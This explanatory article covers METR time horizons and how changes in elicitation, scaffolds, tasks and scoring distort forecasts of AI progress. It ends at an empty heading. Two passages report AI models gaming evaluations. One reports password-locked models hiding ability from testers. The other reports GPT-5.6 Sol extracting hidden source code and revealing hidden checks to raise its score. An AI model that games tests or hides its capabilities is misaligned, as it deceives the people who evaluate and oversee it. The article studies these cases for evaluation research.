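# Forecasting AI progress from older models, and correcting for changes in elicitation

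## What does it mean to elicit a capability from an AI model?

Elicitation means drawing out what a trained AI model can do. Researchers who test a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) choose the wording of the question, the tools the model may use, the program that connects it to those tools, and how much text it may produce per attempt. Sometimes they also train it a little further first. All of these choices can change the score. A result such as "solves 60% of the tasks" therefore depends on both the model and how it was tested, and anyone comparing models from different years needs to know whether the testing changed too.

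### How developers make a model

A language model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are called weights, and training adjusts them. Developers first train the network on an enormous body of text. The network predicts what comes next, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing text but not much use as an assistant. Given a question, a base model may answer it, or may continue with four more questions, because exam papers list questions one after another.

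Developers then post-train the base model, which means training it further to follow instructions, use tools or reason at length. The weights then stay fixed unless someone trains the model again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of over 100 independent experts, notes that improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use. Earlier gains came largely from bigger models and from more data and computing power in initial training. Testers can influence how much computing power a model gets at the time of use, so this shift has made their choice of test method more important.

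### What the tester adds

The easiest thing to change is the prompt, the text the model receives. A tester can put a few solved examples before the question to show the model what form the answer should take, or ask the model to reason step by step. Step-by-step reasoning helps because the model produces its answer piece by piece and can use the intermediate results it has written to work out later steps.

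A model on its own only produces text. To let it act, the tester wraps it in a scaffold (often called a "harness"), a program that finds commands in the model's text, runs them with tools such as a command line or a web browser, and adds the output to the prompt. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long task exceeds this limit, the scaffold must cut earlier material or replace it with a summary.

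Elicitation also involves a token budget, which caps how many tokens a model may use in one attempt. Tokens are the chunks of text, each about the size of a short word, that models read and write. Commonly used caps vary widely. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, allowed between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt on its main tests, ten to a thousand times the usual limits.

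Repeated sampling means collecting several answers from a model and counting the task as solved if any of them is right. It can raise scores because a model's output is partly random, so the same question may get different answers. This test is more lenient than ordinary use, where somebody has to know which answer is right. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers in a single attempt and gave credit if any was correct. When they graded only the first or the last submission, solve rates fell on most of their benchmarks.

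Fine-tuning goes further than other elicitation methods because it changes the model's weights. The tester trains the model on examples of the kind of work the test requires. This is technically the same as post-training, but it counts as elicitation because the tester does it, whereas any training the developer did before release is part of the model being tested.

METR (2024), a research organisation that measures how much AI systems can do on their own, published guidelines on the minimum a tester should do to elicit a model's capabilities. Under these guidelines, the tester should give the model at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools, room to reason, a command line whose output it can read, and some way of handling tasks too long for its context window. If there are several versions of the model or scaffold, the tester should use the result from the best-performing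 one.

### One task, tested two ways

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes a task from METR's collection that takes a skilled person about 56 minutes. The model has to write a Python script that converts data files from one format to another, and it has to infer the conversion rules from example files.

Suppose a tester pastes the instructions and examples into a bare prompt. The model replies with a script, and the tester runs it on fresh data. The script is nearly right, but it reads 03/04 as the third of April, while a close look at the examples shows that the month comes first. The model scores zero for this error, which it had no chance to catch because it never ran its code.

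The same model, with the same weights, can also be run in a loop, where a scaffold executes its commands and returns the output. The model lists the files, opens the examples, writes the script, and runs it on an example that comes with the correct output. Two records have the wrong dates. With those errors now in its context, the model corrects the rule, runs the script again, finds no differences, and submits. It passes the task with the same knowledge of Python it had before.

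That run is invented, but it uses the same loop METR used for most models in the 2025 study. The model writes one command, the scaffold executes it and returns the output, and the cycle repeats until the model submits an answer or hits its usage limit. The transcripts that Kwa and colleagues reproduce show real recoveries of this sort. On a small debugging task, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet first put new code in the wrong place, then made several edits that produced indentation errors and duplicated methods, and finally fixed the problem by rewriting the whole file. An older model, GPT-4 Turbo, introduced a misplaced backslash on the same kind of task, repeatedly failed to fix it, and gave up. The loop supplies error messages, but a model may still be unable to use them.

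Scaffolds can be much more complex than this. OpenAI's o1 seemed to struggle to act as an agent, so METR ran it in a scaffold called Triframe. The model drafts a plan, proposes six commands (three that follow the plan and three that ignore it) and scores each command twice. Triframe then executes the command with the best average score. Adding complexity does not always help much, though. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, cites a score of about 74% for a deliberately minimal scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source software projects.

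### Why a score is a lower bound

Solving a task shows that a model has the ability, once testers have checked that it didn't memorise the solution, guess luckily, or find a trick that satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the work. Failure is much weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability, since the model given the bare prompt above failed at a task it could do.

METR's guidelines sort failures by how easily a tester could fix them. Some are "spurious", such as when a bug cuts off the instructions, the model refuses on ethical grounds, or it submits its answer unchecked with most of its budget left. Others are "real", meaning they have no obvious fix, such as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. Some failures fall in between because fixing them involves a trade-off. An agent that checks every step carefully may run out of tokens on a long task, but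 making it less careful would hurt its performance on other tasks. METR acknowledged that it based these categories on experience and had not confirmed them by experiment, so the border between spurious and real is partly a matter of judgement.

It can be hard to judge whether an old model's failure is spurious. In one run that Kwa and colleagues show, davinci-002, a model of the GPT-3 generation, was reminded of the exact format for calling a tool but still wrote its commands in a different one, so none of them could run. METR lists failure to follow simple formatting as spurious. Davinci-002 would quite likely have failed the task anyway, but this run is poor evidence of that.

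*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, a 2024 paper, describes models fine-tuned to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contains a certain password. A tester without the password sees the weaker model's scores, even though the stronger ability is still present. The researchers tested how much of that ability fine-tuning could recover. They created these models because, as they note, only a few natural cases of hidden ability were known. The experiment therefore shows that a large ability can stay hidden, but not that this is common.

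The size of the understatement varies from test to test. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the token limit from 64,000 to 5 million added about 12 percentage points, averaged over six models, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. On HealthBench, which tests clinical reasoning, raising the limit from 16,000 to 10 million added less than half a point. A tester who used only the lower limits could not have known which score would rise substantially with more tokens.

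The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured score and the score it would reach with better elicitation. Nobody knows the best possible elicitation method for any model, so "better" needs a practical reference point. In the evaluation protocol that accompanies its guidelines, METR (2024) suggests asking whether another team could rapidly and predictably raise the score. If so, the gap is still too wide for the result to count as a fair estimate.

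### How METR computes a time horizon

Most benchmarks report the percentage of tasks solved. This makes it difficult to compare models released years apart, because a test that was hard in 2020 can be trivial a few years later. METR's time horizon instead measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time.

The calculation starts with how long tasks take people. For the 2025 study, Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks range from one-second decisions, such as choosing which file probably contains a password, to projects of many hours. The study drew on more than 800 timed attempts by professionals with about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, or a researcher's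 estimate for the 21 tasks without timings.

Then the models try. Each one made about eight attempts at each task, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and for each model the researchers fitted an S-shaped (logistic) curve to that decline:

p = σ( β × (log h − log t) )

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability. Fitting the curve to each model's results gives β, which sets how steeply p falls as t increases, and h, the time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half.

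For a hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and β equal to 1, using natural logarithms, the formula gives an 80% chance of success on a 15-minute task, 50% on a one-hour task and 20% on a four-hour task. The model's 80% horizon is therefore a quarter of its 50% horizon. This is close to the study's results, in which the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

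A model can complete some tasks longer than its time horizon, and it normally fails some shorter ones. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* loosely describes the horizon as the longest task a model can complete, but OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes and completed several tasks of over four hours. According to METR's page of current figures, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. People also often misread the horizon as how long an AI system can run unattended, which it does not measure.

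Kwa and colleagues define h for an "agent", meaning a model plus its scaffold, so h depends partly on elicitation. METR now begins each evaluation by trying the new model on a small development set of tasks, which it uses to choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures. It then runs the model six times on each task in a separate test set, and afterwards checks for cheating and for attempts that ran short of tokens. Keeping the two sets separate prevents the tester from tuning the scaffold to the test.

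The last step is to fit a trend to the horizons. If horizons grow exponentially at a steady rate, their logarithms fall on a straight line when plotted against the models' release dates. With base-2 logarithms, a rise of one unit is one doubling, so the doubling time is one divided by the slope. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days for frontier models from 2019 to 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They thought growth might have been faster since the start of 2024. In May 2026, METR added a warning that horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

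### Why old models need scores

GPT-2, the oldest model in the study, had a horizon of about two seconds. Roughly six years later, o3's horizon was 110 minutes, which is 3,300 times as long, or between 11 and 12 doublings. Without GPT-2 and its near successors, o3's score would be just as impressive, but there would be no starting point for measuring how fast horizons grew over those six years.

Forecasts depend more on the rate of progress than on the latest score. Kwa and colleagues calculated when models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Starting from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days, they would reach it about 4.8 years after o1's release. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the date would be 0.6 years later. If the doubling time were twice as long, the date would be 4.8 years later. The estimated doubling time depends on the old models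 as much as on the new ones.

Those old scores are also the least reliable. METR has re-measured some older models but could not do so for others. GPT-2's context window was too small for the scaffold, so Kwa and colleagues gave it a zero on every task outside the set of very short ones, reasoning that the much stronger davinci-002 had also scored zero on the longer tasks. The original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were no longer available, so their points on the chart come from stand-ins that OpenAI advertises as equivalent, plotted at the release dates of the originals.

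## How does a changing test method distort a trend?

Estimating a doubling time means comparing old models with new ones, but testers rarely ran both in the same way. If test methods improved over that period, some of the rise in scores came from better testing. We can work out the effect on the trend with a little algebra.

### Two slopes in one line

For a model released at date t, let y(t) be the base-2 logarithm of its measured time horizon. It has two parts:

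y(t) = a(t) + e(t)

The term a(t) is the model's ability, meaning the log horizon it would reach with full elicitation. The elicitation term e(t) is zero or negative, and its size is the elicitation gap, the number of doublings by which the actual test fell short of that horizon. A value of −1 means that weak testing halved the measured horizon.

Now let both parts change steadily with release date, so that a(t) = a₀ + At and e(t) = e₀ + Et. Adding them gives

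y(t) = (a₀ + e₀) + (A + E)t

A line fitted to the published scores has slope A + E. The models' rate of improvement is A alone, so the fitted slope is biased by E. The slopes add in this way even if neither a nor e follows a straight line. Kwa and colleagues fit their trend by ordinary least squares, where the slope is the covariance of y with release date divided by the variance of release date. Covariances add, so the slope fitted to y always equals the slope fitted to a plus the slope fitted to e.

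The constant e₀ moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. If every test since 2019 had halved the measured horizon, the estimated doubling time would still be correct. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), which compares scaffolds on a benchmark for general assistants, treats METR's horizons as lower bounds limited by elicitation. That is a fair reading, but it doesn't by itself cast doubt on the trend, which is distorted when the elicitation gap differs systematically between older and newer models.

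In an invented example, a 2023 model scores 4 minutes at release and 8 minutes when re-tested with 2026 methods. A model released 36 months later scores 256 minutes with those 2026 methods. By the scores at release, the horizon grew from 4 to 256 minutes, which is six doublings, or one every 6 months. With 2026 methods for both models, it grew from 8 to 256 minutes, which is five doublings, or one every 7.2 months. If we treat the 2026 methods as full elicitation for now, A is five doublings in 36 months and E is one. To combine them, we add the rates rather than the doubling times: 1/7.2 + 1/36 = 1/6 doublings per month.

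A horizon of one working month (167 hours) is about 5.3 doublings beyond 256 minutes. The newer model's successors would reach it in 32 months at the faster rate and 38 months at the slower one. Test methods may keep improving too, so the slower rate isn't necessarily the right one for a forecast.

One spurious doubling distorts the trend less over a longer period. It makes up a sixth of the apparent progress in this example, but would make up about a twelfth of the progress between GPT-2 and o3. Where it falls also matters, because models at the two ends of the period have the most influence on a least-squares fit. GPT-2 is at one end of METR's chart, but Kwa and colleagues found that leaving out the zeros they assigned to it had a negligible effect on their results.

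### As-released, same-method and best-method trends

Both doubling times in the example are correct answers, to different questions.

An as-released trend scores each model with the methods in use when it came out. It shows how much people could get out of the leading models at each date, given what they then knew about using them. Better elicitation counts as progress here, so E belongs in the answer. METR's public chart is largely an as-released trend. For a new model, METR may use a scaffold as simple as the ReAct loop, the more elaborate Triframe, or a commercial coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex. Scaffolds vary less in the older part of the chart. Kwa and colleagues list the scaffolds used for twelve models, ten of which ran in the same basic scaffold.

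A same-method trend compares the scores of models tested with the same method. It shows how much better newer models are with that method. A company wants to know this if it has built its own scaffold and is deciding whether to replace the model inside it.

A best-method trend scores each model with the best method known today for that model. This comes closest to measuring A. Suppose a simpler command format and some fine-tuning raise the 2023 model's horizon to 16 minutes, while no known method gets the newer model above 256 minutes. The best-method trend then shows four doublings in 36 months, or one every 9 months.

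The best-method trend has a practical weakness, because the best known method for a model depends on how hard people have looked for one. Few people try to get more from a model that its developer has already replaced, so an old model's best-method score may fall further below what the model can do than a new model's score does.

The error is computing one trend and reporting it as another. In the example, the as-released horizon doubled every 6 months, but this doesn't mean that models got twice as good every 6 months, because one of the six doublings came from testers getting better at their work.

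### Which way the bias runs

The bias has the same sign as E. If the elicitation gap shrinks over time, E is positive and the published trend is too steep. This is the case in the example so far, with weak testing in 2023 and better testing in 2026.

The gap between what a model can do and what a test measures can also widen from older models to newer ones, which makes progress look slower than it is. Suppose testers have spent three years improving their methods for the 2023 model, and its accepted score is now 8 minutes. The new model has been out for a week, and a tester runs it in a 2023 scaffold, where it scores 64 minutes. The chart shows three doublings in 36 months, or one a year. With 2026 methods, the new model would have scored 256 minutes, and the chart would show a doubling every 7.2 months.

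Real testers work under this sort of pressure. METR says one evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, because runs break and people have to review suspicious successes by hand. Effort also varies between models. Kwa and colleagues report spending around two to three engineer-weeks each on o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the other models used the same scaffolding with at most minor changes. Those two models came out in 2024, late in the study period. If the extra work raised their scores, it made the trend up to that point look somewhat steeper, though Kwa and colleagues don't estimate by how much.

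A chart that testers update at each release can have both biases. Early points may be too low because methods were poor, and the newest point may be too low because nobody has had time to learn how to use the model. The long-run slope would then be too steep and the last stretch too flat, so an apparent recent slowdown calls for particular caution.

### Why one fixed method is not neutral

Using the same method for every model looks like the obvious cure. It removes any change in the method, but the fit between the method and the model can still change. The invented example now has four scores:

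| | Tested with 2023 methods | Tested with 2026 methods |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 model | 4 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 2026 model | 64 minutes | 256 minutes |

The newer model is four doublings ahead when both models are tested with 2023 methods, and five when both are tested with 2026 methods. The gaps differ because the newer methods double the old model's horizon but quadruple the new one's. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of the method depends on the model. The split of the as-released trend's six doublings therefore depends on which change comes first in the calculation. Five come from the model and one from the method if the method changes first, but four come from the model and two from the method if the model changes first.

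METR's change of testing software in January 2026 is a small real example. METR (2026) moved its tests from Vivaria, its own software, to Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute developed, and ran five models on the same tasks in both as a check. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes in Vivaria and 6.0 in Inspect. Claude Opus 4.5, a much newer model, had a horizon of 289 minutes in Vivaria and 270 in Inspect. The two models are therefore about 5.0 doublings apart in Vivaria and 5.5 in Inspect, so the measured rate of progress differs by roughly 10%. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria, which METR took as reasonable evidence that those models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and its prompts.

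This result is tentative because the uncertainty intervals for single models were much wider than the differences between systems. The effect also did not simply follow age, since o3's horizon fell in the move too, while that of the slightly older Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not. When METR ran three of the models on its newer task set, each had almost the same horizon in both systems.

Token budgets give a clearer reason to expect a bias that varies with model generation. McFadyen and colleagues compared three successive models from each of two developers, keeping the scaffold, prompts and budgets the same within each benchmark. The newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. A small fixed budget would hide much of that advantage and make progress look too slow. They recommend comparing generations at matched budgets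 over a wide range, and reporting a curve of performance against tokens instead of one score. They note that even a common set-up doesn't guarantee full elicitation, because a model might do better if the same tokens were spread over separate attempts.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that a score depends jointly on the model M and the harness H (their word for the scaffold), which they write as B(M, H). The variance in scores across many pairings therefore comes from the models, the harnesses and the interaction between them. Running every model in one fixed harness gives a clean ranking, but only for that harness. In one case they cite, adding a single search tool to otherwise identical infrastructure reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks. They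 would accept either a fixed harness that researchers disclose or a grid in which each model runs in several harnesses.

Their paper is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from public leaderboards. Their main claim is that the harness often matters more than the model, but they limit this to long tasks and models of comparable strength. It doesn't extend to a gap as wide as the one between GPT-2 and a model from 2026, where the model clearly matters more than the harness.

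At that distance it's also hard to find a method that works for both models. METR left GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 out of its January update partly because they would have needed significant changes to how the scaffold calls tools. Without such changes the old model fails because of formatting, but with them the two models are no longer tested by strictly the same method.

### New models come with new scaffolds

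A reader who has all four scores in the table can see how much of the gain came from the model, how much came from the method, and how the two interact. Published data usually include only the scores for the old model with old methods (top left) and the new model with new methods (bottom right). Nobody can tell from those two scores alone, 4 minutes and 256 minutes, whether the methods contributed one doubling, two or none.

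*CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an identification problem, meaning that the data cannot determine the quantity of interest, however carefully they are analysed. The paper examines whether recent models have improved more on hard tasks than on easy ones. It divides models into those released before and after OpenAI's o1-preview of September 2024, which it treats as the start of the "reasoning era". Newer models almost never run in scaffolds from before that date, so the era of the model and the era of the scaffold are nearly collinear. They change together so closely that a regression cannot separate their effects.

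A regression with a term for each shows the difficulty:

y = c + A·t + E·s

Here t is the model's release date and s is the date of the test method. If every model is tested with the methods of its own time, s equals t and the equation becomes y = c + (A + E)·t. The data therefore determine only the sum A + E. If you add half a doubling per year to A and subtract it from E, the line fits equally well.

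A few exceptions to the pattern make it possible to estimate each slope separately, but only imprecisely. If t and s have a correlation of 0.95, the standard error on each slope is about three times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. Adding more models that follow the pattern reduces these errors only slowly, because t and s stay highly correlated.

Meng and colleagues looked at METR's data on the hardest tasks, those that take people more than four hours, and kept only models run in a single scaffold that was used both before and after September 2024. Only one newer model remained, and its developer hadn't trained it for reasoning. They found the same pattern in results from SWE-bench Verified.

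Good testing practice strengthens the link between model and method, because testers who try to give each model a fair chance will choose a method that suits it. METR, for instance, chose Triframe for o1 because of how that model behaved.

Separating growth in ability from changes in elicitation takes an extra assumption or extra data. If we assume that a better method multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor, re-testing a single old model is enough. The 2023 model's horizon doubled from 4 to 8 minutes with 2026 methods, so the 2026 model tested with 2023 methods should score half of 256, or 128 minutes. In the invented table it scores 64, so the assumption would have given an estimate twice too high. We could instead assume that elicitation has never become worse over time, which would make the as-released trend an upper limit on the growth of ability, but this assumption can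 fail if a new model is tested in haste.

Collecting the extra data would require running old models in new scaffolds and new models in old ones. Meng and colleagues point out that developers no longer serve the leading models from before September 2024, so nobody can collect their missing scores on a new benchmark. They instead used a programming benchmark without a scaffold. They describe performance on agent tasks as the sum of a model term, a scaffold term, a model-scaffold interaction term and a task term, but do not claim to be able to estimate each one.

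The problem affects the explanation of a trend more than the trend itself. A forecaster who only wants to extend the as-released line can still estimate A + E. The separate values of A and E matter when a forecast assumes that one of them will change, for example because there is little left to gain from better scaffolds.

### Tasks, leaks and scoring rules also change

Parts of a test other than elicitation also change over the years. Each change affects the slope of the fitted line, and its effect is easy to mistake for an effect of elicitation.

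The tasks themselves may change. METR's January update enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks, by adding 73 and removing 15, and revised another 53. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR attributes most of the change in individual estimates to the new tasks and to random variation between runs, and only a small share to the move to Inspect. The two trends aren't perfectly comparable because they include slightly different models.

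METR concluded that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the update measures a slightly different quantity. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but METR calculated it using the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The revision also shows that the categories overlap in practice. Some of the altered tasks had confusing instructions, and others had faulty scoring or were easy to cheat on.

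Test questions can also leak into training data, so a model may recall an answer without working it out. The usual worry is that leaks inflate newer models' scores more, because a public test has been online for longer by the time developers train them. METR keeps most of its tasks private for this reason. Leaks can also help older models more. Meng and colleagues had found an extra gain for newer models on hard problems, and it became somewhat larger when they kept only problems that had appeared after each model's release. This is consistent with leaks having helped the older models more, although the filter also changed which problems each model faced. Training on material that only resembles the test is a different problem, which testers can try to even out by fine-tuning every model on similar material first.

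Scoring rules can also distort a trend. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its tests more often than any other public model METR had run in its ReAct scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment, or using a strategy the task forbids, to get a better result. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. It also included code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a hidden set of checks.

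The model's time horizon depends enormously on what happens to those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | METR gives none |

The highest figure is at least 4.6 doublings above the lowest. At 131 days per doubling, that is about 20 months of progress, even though the model, scaffold and tokens were the same. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for a model this strong, which is why the interval is so wide. METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its contemporaries.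 That's a reasonable way to assess risk, but because the judgement relies partly on the trend, it can't be used as new evidence for the trend.

Counting cheating as failure for every model would still distort the trend if newer models cheat more often. Some might have solved the task honestly if they hadn't found the shortcut, but their attempts would still be scored as failures. As cheating became more common, their measured horizons would fall further below their ability.

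Scoring is easier to revisit than elicitation. Researchers who have kept the transcripts can apply a new scoring rule to old runs even after the developer has withdrawn the model, but testing a better scaffold requires running the model again. Researchers can also redo the statistics without the model. METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026. In a note that month, METR (2026) said it was unclear whether certain alternative statistical models would push its estimates outside the existing confidence intervals, but thought this fairly unlikely.

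Scoring and elicitation are hard to separate here too. METR believes that the prompts in a scaffold and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. A tester who rewrites a prompt to discourage cheating may therefore change the model's score under METR's standard rule, even if the model's ability to do the work stays the same.

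## How much more could older models do when the test method improved?

Researchers can measure the effect of a test method by changing the method while keeping the model fixed. They did this several times between 2022 and 2024, with models that developers have since replaced. Some changes of method added nothing, and one raised the share of tasks a model solved about tenfold.

### GPT-4 before and after post-training

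METR ran one of these experiments in March 2024 to learn how much stronger a model might become after a safety test if the developer kept improving it or somebody stole the weights. The test set had 195 tasks in 12 families, such as building a small web server, repairing faulty servers and answering science questions with a browser. Question answering and reasoning made up about 60% of the task weighting.

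METR first tested three versions of GPT-4 (the base model, OpenAI's first release, and its June 2023 update) in a basic scaffold that offered only a command line and Python. It then tested the June version in three more elaborate scaffolds. The first used OpenAI's own format for chat and tool calls, and the second added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. In the third, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a copy of the model fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings picked one. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens, by which point scores had levelled off.

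In the basic scaffold, the base model solved 5% of the tasks and the June version solved 30%. That gain was about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the best scaffold. The best scaffold raised the June version's score from 30% to 38%, but this increase was not statistically significant. If the confidence interval is symmetrical, it includes both zero and sixteen points, so better scaffolding may have done nothing or may have helped a good deal. Two agents from outside METR, AutoGPT and a LangChain version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than the basic scaffold with the same model.

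METR said its estimates might be too high because it chose tasks that it expected to distinguish between these agents, and kept some task families only after an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo had solved a task in them. It also spent just a day or two on prompts for the base model, so the true starting point was probably above 5%.

Other reasons point the opposite way. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, and it left out obvious techniques such as training the model on human demonstrations. Abilities that matter more for safety might also have more room to improve, because OpenAI had not already optimised for them. METR developed its methods mainly on GPT-4 and then reused them on GPT-3.5 Turbo. With equal effort the older model might have scored higher, which would narrow the gap between the two models and make the scaffold gain look larger by comparison.

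OpenAI's post-training was part of the product, so most of the rise from 5% to 30% counts as progress in the model, and only the last eight points came from the tester. This distinction is harder to make for the older models on METR's time-horizon chart, because GPT-2 and davinci-002 are base models. If a base GPT-4 did this badly in an agent scaffold, the scores of much weaker base models may also understate what they could have done with some post-training.

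### Converting a gain into training compute

Eight points on METR's tasks and eight points on a maths exam are not the same amount of progress. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which training compute (the computing power spent on training) would have to grow to match the benefit of a technique. The calculation has four steps:

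1. Take a model trained with compute C and measure its score without the technique.
2. Measure the score p* of a model trained with the same compute, now with the technique.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute at which a model without the technique would also reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

One example is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason step by step by showing it solved problems with the working written out. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues tried this on several sizes of Google's PaLM. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, PaLM with 62 billion parameters (weights) and chain of thought outscored PaLM with 540 billion parameters and an ordinary prompt. Google had trained both on the same amount of text, so the larger model had used about 9 times as much training compute (540/62). On this test, chain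 of thought therefore helped the smaller model more than about 9 times as much training compute would have, though the model wrote up to ten times as much text per answer.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They applied the method to published results, and most techniques came out above 5:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | about 2 on two benchmarks, over 26 on another | 5 to 50 times higher |
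| Chain of thought | about 9 or more on several benchmarks | up to 10 times higher |
| A trained verifier that picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 on school maths | 200 times higher |
| An agent that searches through possible actions (LATS) | over 10 on short programming tasks | about 80 times higher |
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | none on translation, over 20 on factual knowledge | unchanged |
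| Fine-tuning on human demonstrations and ratings (InstructGPT) | none on many benchmarks, over 3,900 on following instructions | unchanged |

The figure for LATS comes from comparing an older model, GPT-3.5, in the LATS scaffold with GPT-4 given a few examples in the prompt. GPT-3.5 scored higher, although outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about ten times that of GPT-3.5. The figure of 3,900 for InstructGPT deserves less weight because the human raters judged the same quality that the fine-tuning was meant to improve.

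Step 3 is the weak one because often no larger model matches the improved score, and someone then has to draw a curve of score against compute and read C′ off it. In one maths experiment, a verifier trained on human checks of each reasoning step raised accuracy by 8 points over one trained only on final answers. With the simpler verifier, a model with about 200 times the training compute had scored 20 points higher. If accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, the better verifier improved accuracy as much as multiplying training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

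If the larger model had scored only 10 points higher, the same 8-point improvement would count as a gain of 200^(8/10), or about 69, even though the technique had worked exactly as well as before. A flatter curve therefore gives a larger estimate for the same improvement. For Minerva, Google's maths model, a fitted line gave a gain of 1.2 million on one benchmark from fine-tuning combined with a majority vote over many answers. Davidson and colleagues thought some of these estimates were implausibly high.

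They also repeated the chain-of-thought estimate with a different family of models, because PaLM's largest version was trained on too little text for its size and so was a weak competitor. On seven of eight datasets, the gain fell to between 1.2 and 2. These datasets were mostly less mathematical, which probably explains part of the drop. On the eighth, chain of thought added more than ten points to the largest model's score, but the formula gave a gain of 0.05, which would imply great harm. This estimate was meaningless because the largest model had done worse than a smaller one without chain of thought, so the fitted line sloped downwards.

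The difference between the two chain-of-thought estimates, gains of 9 and 1.5, matters when a forecaster converts compute into time. If training compute grew fourfold a year, a gain of 9 would equal about 19 months of growth, and a gain of 1.5 about three and a half months.

### Flat curves that turned upward

Results on BIG-Bench Hard show that a change of prompt can alter how scores rise with model size. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), the benchmark consists of 23 tasks from the larger BIG-Bench collection on which the best reported model had not beaten the average human rater. Suzgun and colleagues, who assembled it in 2022, found several tasks on which larger models did hardly better than small ones when asked for the answer directly. When the prompt included chain-of-thought examples, the larger models scored higher and the flat curves turned upward. Anyone who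 had extended the flat curves would have predicted little progress on tasks that existing models could already do better with a different prompt.

*Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* found that worked examples with invalid reasoning improved the performance of OpenAI's Codex about as much as examples with valid reasoning. This suggests that worked examples helped the models mainly by getting them to write out intermediate steps, rather than by teaching them how to reason, which fits the idea that the examples drew out an ability the models already had.

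Whether larger models do worse on a task can depend on the prompt. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports four tasks on which larger PaLM models did worse than smaller ones. With one solved example in the prompt, the decline either disappeared or reversed at the largest size.

Very old models may gain less from these methods. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) describes prompting and fine-tuning methods that helped only models above a certain size. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), fine-tuning on instructions improved the performance of models with 68 and 137 billion parameters on new kinds of task, but worsened it for models with 8 billion or fewer. The largest GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, so chain of thought would probably add little to its score.

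But if one method fails to improve a small model, another might still work. InstructGPT used a different method that included human ratings, and Davidson and colleagues report that its 1.3-billion-parameter version beat the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on three benchmarks.

BIG-Bench Hard was a standard reasoning test for several years, until newer models needed a harder one. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) describes weaknesses in the old set, including shortcuts. In one task, for example, models had to name a shape from drawing commands, and the answer was always "triangle" when the commands drew three lines. Some of the old scores may therefore reflect shortcuts rather than reasoning.

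### GPT-4 on real software issues

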